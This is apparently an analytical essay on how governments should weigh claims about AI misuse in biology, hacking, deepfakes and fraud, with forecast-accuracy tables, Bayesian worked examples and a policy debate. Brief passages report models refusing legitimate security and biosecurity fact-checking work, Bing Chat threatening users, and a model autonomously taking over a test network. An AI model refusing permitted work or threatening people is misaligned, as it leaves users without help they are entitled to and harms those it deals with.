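| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
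| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters knew the current scores, which the biologists did not, and had to predict only a year ahead. Their largest error was on the hacking benchmark, the one most relevant to misuse. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. The rating change is a weaker test of their predictions, because a company can raise its rating as a precaution without measuring any uplift.

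The laboratory trial doesn't fit neatly into this pattern, because the share of beginners who finish is neither a model's test score nor a measure of harm. The forecasters overestimated uplift, which falls between what a model can do and what people do with it. A more accurate summary is that forecasters have underestimated test scores and overestimated how quickly higher scores lead to uplift or harm.

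This is probably because harm requires several things at once. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic as a product of six quantities: how many people have a given level of education, what share could make a virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would then die. A better chatbot mainly changes the share who could make a virus. In Righetti's main scenario, AI also helps with planning and leads more people to try, and the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, and most of the uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed on what the models could do.

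A product of several factors can also jump once the last small factor grows. This may have happened with hacking in autumn 2026, when a free tool let attackers use abilities that models had had for some time. Anyone who had concluded from 2019 and 2024 that warnings of harm come too early would have been unprepared.

For rare disasters the second half of the pattern can't be tested at all. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. After $T$ years without one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of

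$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^{T}$$

which takes about 90 years to reach three. A quiet decade therefore hardly counts against the pessimist.

Forecasts that give an event a higher probability can be checked sooner, but only if the question is clear. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No such attack caused a catastrophe in that time, but insurgents in Iraq set off bombs with tanks of chlorine in 2007, so both optimists and pessimists could claim to have been right.

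### Remembered failures and heeded warnings

Collections of old predictions favour the memorable ones. GPT-2 is a popular example because people find the contrast between "too dangerous to release" and a program that wrote about underwater fires funny. Few people mention the 2018 forecast about phishing, which was broadly right. Vendors, by contrast, remind customers of the predictions they got right. The formal studies are better because they publish every question, but they have scored only the questions settled so far, which in the 2022 tournament were 38 of 172. Many of the 38 were about slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

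Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. Europol's "may" and Deloitte's "could" are consistent with almost any outcome. The NCSC uses defined terms, so its forecasts are easier to prove wrong, but it would be unreasonable to rate it lower for that.

A predicted harm may also not happen because people acted on the warning. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model until November 2019, so the lack of misuse before then is weak evidence of what an immediate release would have done. But no wave of misuse followed once anyone could download the model, so the delay was probably not what had prevented one.

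The case is less clear for the 2024 elections. That February, American regulators declared that the ban on unsolicited robocalls with artificial voices covered AI voice clones. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the US election. Most of those users were probably joking, and anyone determined to deceive could have used an open model. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates suggest a simpler explanation, that propagandists had always had cheap ways to make fakes.

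Biological risk will raise the same problem. The experts in the 2025 study estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies secured their models and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. If governments and companies adopt these safeguards and no epidemic occurs, its absence won't show whether the safeguards worked or the warning was exaggerated.

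| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005: 50% chance of an unconventional attack in five years | Chlorine bombs in Iraq, no catastrophe | Harm probably too high, but the wording is unclear |
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018: cheap targeted phishing, voice impersonation | Both arrived | Little error on capability; the time window was wide |
| OpenAI, February 2019: GPT-2 could be used for fake news, spam and phishing | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Harm more than three years early |
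| Europol, 2022: as much as 90% of online content synthetic by 2026 | About half of new articles in one 2025 sample | Prevalence apparently far too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: 9.7% (superforecasters) and 24.6% (experts) for four AI results | All four occurred | Capability too late |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Serious incidents more than doubled; AI's share unknown | Direction right; too early on malware novices |
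| Press and experts, January 2024: deepfakes will disrupt elections | 78 known cases, half of them not deceptive | Prevalence and harm too high |
| Deloitte, May 2024: US fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027 | $20.9 billion of all reported losses in 2025, against $22 billion on its path | Close for all fraud; far above the reported AI losses |
| Williams and colleagues, survey of winter 2024–25: AI matches top virology team after 2030 | April 2025 | Capability more than five years late |
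| Epoch AI, 2025 scores: five benchmarks | Two nearly exact, two too low, one too high | Capability in hacking 20 points too low |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | Models took over an undefended test network alone | Capability too late; real attacks open to dispute |
| Parry and colleagues, 2025: 27% of novices with AI finish the core tasks | 5.2% | Uplift too high |

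## How a threat assessment should weigh claims

An analyst in a ministry or a police force usually first sees a claim about AI misuse in a headline or a vendor's report, before anyone has tested it. The record of past predictions doesn't justify discounting every claim by the same amount, because forecasters have tended to expect capabilities too late and harm too early. It is better to ask six questions about each claim and then decide how much the answers should change one's mind.

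### Six questions

A claim about a tool may be that it exists, that it works, that it gives uplift, that criminals use it widely or that it causes added harm. Writers often support one of these claims with evidence for another. Bengio and colleagues, for example, write that underground markets sell AI tools that "lower the skill threshold for conducting attacks". The sales are well documented, but a lower skill threshold would be uplift, and Hughes and colleagues found little sign of it among beginners on criminal forums.

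A threat assessment should check what any percentage is a share of. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Nobody could calculate that share, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. In their chapter on cyberattacks, they explain that the 77% refers to flaws the organisers had planted. That result is still impressive, but it is a weaker guide to how many natural flaws an attacker would find.

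The analyst should also ask how anyone knew that AI was involved. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350 people) said someone had made a fake intimate image of them. These victims can recognize a fake more easily than someone who heard a cloned voice, because they know whether they posed for such a picture. But they still can't tell whether the culprit used a nudifier or ordinary photo-editing software. An AI company's records or a seized computer would be much stronger evidence of AI use, and a gang's reputation for using AI is among the weakest.

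The weight of an uplift claim depends on what the people without AI had instead. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, they had the internet, which is the right baseline for an amateur. The gain also depended on the task. Beginners with AI scored 5.4 times as high as those without it on the Virology Capabilities Test (0.277 against 0.051), but 4.0 times as high on a test about human pathogens. The overall figure of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, which is larger than a ratio of the same scores.

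An assessment should record which model the researchers tested and when, because a paper's evidence can be months older than its publication date. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but their evidence was from before December 2025. Two months after publication, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company network on its own.

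Finally, an assessor should ask whether the source would have published the opposite result. A company that sells protection against AI attacks has little reason to announce that AI made no difference. Active Site's laboratory trial is much less open to this doubt, because Hong and colleagues registered it publicly before the participants began. Two funders, one of them an AI industry group, each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. However, the board had to authorise publication after considering the risks, and a large uplift would have been riskier to publish. The board might have withheld such a result, but the public registration would have made its absence easy to notice.

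### From answers to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a newspaper reports that Mockbird, the voice-cloning service, makes swindlers' calls succeed more often. Only one in twenty earlier tools sold on that promise kept it, so the analyst starts at 5%. She guesses that newspapers would run such a story 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, since a seller's boast makes good copy either way. The story is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true:

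$$\frac{1}{19}\times 2 = \frac{2}{19}, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{2}{21} \approx 9.5\%$$

Then an independent laboratory compares callers with and without Mockbird, and those with it do better. The analyst thinks that this result had an 80% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so it is eight times as likely if the claim is true:

$$\frac{2}{19}\times 8 = \frac{16}{19}, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{16}{35} \approx 46\%$$

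Even after a good independent test supports the claim, it is still slightly more likely to be false than true because it was so doubtful to begin with. A colleague who initially gave the claim a 20% chance of being true would reach 80% on the same evidence. Neither assessor can prove the other's starting estimate wrong, but they can see that they disagree about earlier tools rather than the test.

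### Ten stories, one source

If ten newspapers carry the story and the analyst doubles the odds for each, she arrives at

$$\frac{2^{10}}{19} = \frac{1024}{19}, \qquad \text{a probability of about } 98\%$$

without anyone having tested the tool. The mistake is to treat the ten stories as independent. If nine of the newspapers copied the first, they would have printed the same thing whether or not it was true. Their stories have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 9.5%. If the first newspaper then retracts its story because the reporter made it up, the probability goes back to 5%, however many copies remain online.

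The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks spread from one working paper. A later writer who repeats such a claim adds evidence only by checking it, for instance by asking the police for case records.

A respected publication can also repeat an old number. Bengio and colleagues write in a summary box that "studies show" that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but in the main text they attribute the figure to one study. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 publication, but the figure matches Deeptrace's count from 2019.

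### Null results grow old

Applied mechanically, these questions would lead an analyst to dismiss a claim whenever a good study finds no effect. But a null result may be weak evidence even on the day it appears. At the completion rate in Active Site's trial, the researchers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would therefore have missed a real doubling 64% of the time, while a useless chatbot would have produced a null result 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

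$$\frac{0.64}{0.95} \approx 0.67$$

so somebody who thought a doubling was 50% likely should lower that to about 40%. (This uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, which counts somewhat more strongly against a doubling.)

The result then becomes less relevant as models improve. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no large help, and thinks that each new leading model has a one-in-ten chance of changing that. After four new models, the number that METR counted during the trial alone, her confidence that there is still no large help falls to

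$$0.9 \times 0.9^{4} \approx 0.59$$

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a discussion in which experts saw a growing gap between what tests can show about AI models and what the best models can do in practice.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. That conclusion was defensible in December 2024, and it explicitly covered only the studies and models of the time. Four months later, OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all virologists on a test of troubleshooting. That score doesn't refute the paper's conclusion, but anyone who quotes the conclusion in 2026 as a verdict on today's models is misusing it.

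A positive result from last year is still relevant, because a model that could do something dangerous then can still do it now, particularly if people have downloaded it. But the added harm may shrink as defenders adapt.

### From a laboratory result to a yearly risk

Even a perfect trial measures uplift, while a government wants to know the risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to make the conversion. The forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. They then imagined a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models and gave a new estimate for each possible result:

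| Share of beginners who finish the core tasks with AI | Median forecast of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5%, the same as without AI | 0.3% |
| 25%, a fivefold uplift | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecasters thus expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to slightly more than double the risk. One reason to expect a smaller rise in risk than in laboratory success is that the definition includes accidental releases, which have little to do with amateurs. The medians are roughly what one would get if a third of the original risk rose in proportion to beginners' success:

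$$0.3\% \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 5\right) = 0.7\%$$

A third seems a lot for beginners alone. The forecasters may have taken beginners' success as a sign that AI would also help more skilled people.

The 0.7% figure is a judgement by several dozen people about an event they had almost no data on. The middle half of their original forecasts of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Most had also overestimated how much AI would help in the trial. The 15 who predicted the trial best gave a lower median risk of 0.18%.

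The real result changed their minds only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may have followed the group.

Such forecasts may also prove wrong once the condition is met, as seems to have happened with the fivefold rise in risk that experts predicted in the earlier survey by Williams and colleagues. More expertise might not have helped, since 27 of the 46 experts in that survey reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

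Righetti's model is more transparent because it multiplies separate estimates. Its result is no more certain, but critics can say which estimate they reject.

### Small chances of very large harm

A claim that is probably false can still justify action if the harm would be great enough. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of a protective measure, $H$ the yearly harm if the claim is true, and $e$ the share of that harm the measure would prevent. The measure is worth its cost when the probability of the claim is higher than

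$$p^* = \frac{C}{e\,H}$$

A government might have $100 million a year to spend on one of two measures, each of which would prevent half of the harm it targets. One would protect against voice clones, which a vendor claims add $300 million a year to fraud losses. The other would protect against amateurs with chatbots, based on a claim that the newest models give the fivefold uplift that Parry's forecasters imagined. If that claim is true, the yearly risk of an outbreak is 0.4 percentage points higher, which at $1 trillion an outbreak is an expected loss of $4 billion a year.

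| | Voice clones | Amateur virus-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's probability that the claim is true | 46% | 10% |
| Yearly harm if true | $300 million | $4 billion |
| Probability needed to justify $100 million | 67% | 5% |
| Expected yearly saving | $69 million | $200 million |

The government should fund the measure against viruses, although the claim behind it is much less likely to be true than the fraud claim. It should wait for better evidence for the fraud claim before funding a measure against fraud.

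This reasoning can be abused, because a large enough imagined disaster will justify almost any measure. To guard against this, assessors should examine the inputs as strictly as any other claim. If the added risk is 0.04 percentage points rather than 0.4, the probability needed to justify the measure rises from 5% to 50%, and the measure is no longer worthwhile. An error of that size is quite possible, given how widely the forecasters disagreed.

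### "Very likely" and "could not rule out"

An assessment also has to put its confidence into words. Bengio and colleagues usually do this carefully. They find "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored hackers use AI, but call it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causes are hard to establish. They also grade AI's part in four trends between 2024 and 2025:

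| Threat | Trend | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Steadily high | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising | Apparently limited, and likely secondary to other factors |
| Development of attacks | Rising | Apparently present, but likely secondary to other factors |

The grade "very likely" describes confidence that AI contributed to the rise in phishing, not the size of the contribution, which can be tiny. Bengio and colleagues chose this grade because the task is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report that attackers use AI for it. That is evidence of capability and of some use, but it doesn't show how much phishing there would have been without AI.

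Some of their evidence is also out of date. For data and password theft, they quote Google's November 2025 report, but Google toned down its claims in the same month they published.

They also write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company that adds safeguards whenever it is in doubt will add them to many harmless models, so the safeguards alone are weak evidence of danger. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" and was taking a "precautionary approach". Anthropic made a much stronger claim in September 2026, when it said that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background.

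### How much proof should policy require?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want to adopt measures that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this and similar statements to argue against them. One of the others is from the investor Martin Casado, who wants to keep the existing rules until the marginal risk of AI is clearer.

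The case for a high standard is strong where exaggeration draws money away from defences that work. Britain's NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen in autumn 2026. A company that reads about unstoppable AI hackers may buy a new detection product while leaving old passwords in use, which benefits the vendor more than the company. False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning, which may be right. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends looking at every stage of an attack, partly because the most useful defence may have nothing to do with AI.

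Restrictions also burden people who aren't attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models that refuse too many security questions can hamper defenders. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner had to check it by hand.

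Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence available to governments is a biased sample, and that waiting for more won't remove the bias. AI companies know the most about their own products and choose what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers, meanwhile, tend to study whatever is easy to measure.

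A disaster without precedent also leaves no evidence until it happens. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights were compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, since

$$(1-0.28)^9 \approx 0.05$$

They add that industries have exploited demands for proof before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

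Casper and colleagues also point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had ties to AI and technology companies that the article did not list. The article should have listed them, but these ties don't make its argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues wisely don't rely on them.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents, allow outside assessments and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

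The break-even formula supports much of this. A duty to report incidents is a small burden, so even a small chance of serious harm can justify it. A ban on releasing a kind of model may be very burdensome, so it would need either strong evidence or a very large possible harm to justify it. The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, Bommasani's group also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, but did not specify what regulators should do about them.

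Casper and colleagues overestimate how easily process rules produce good evidence. American companies already had to report child abuse images, yet one vague checkbox on the form led to badly misleading figures about AI. An incident-reporting law needs a form on which companies state what the AI did, how they know, and what the attacker could have done without it.

### Regular trials

METR's proposal for laboratory trials about twice a year would supply some of the missing evidence. The researcher who made it helped run Active Site's trial and presents it as a personal view. Companies take only days or weeks to decide whether to release a model, which is too short for an eight-week experiment, so the trials would run on a schedule separate from releases. AI companies could pay for them jointly, or government institutes could run them. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an extra model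 would add little. The main shortage is people who can organise such a study.

Active Site's trial has made later trials easier to interpret, because researchers now know that about 7% of beginners finish the core tasks without AI. METR's researcher gives the example of an uplift of 15 percentage points, which a future trial with about 75 people per group would detect roughly three times in four. Detecting smaller effects would take more participants or several trials combined.

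The researcher also warns that trials may understate what AI can do outside them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A threat assessment should therefore combine trial results with other evidence. The researcher recommends publishing the methods in full and recording predictions beforehand, as Active Site and the forecasters did.

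Companies need to start work on safeguards before a trial produces an alarming result. The filters that block questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and early versions also refuse legitimate scientific questions. METR's researcher wants companies to build and refine such filters in advance, and to think about which trial results would require them to switch the filters on.

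How long an assessment can wait for trial results depends on whether the decision can be reversed. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards if a trial later finds a large uplift, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a trial that ends six months later comes too late to affect the decision to release them.
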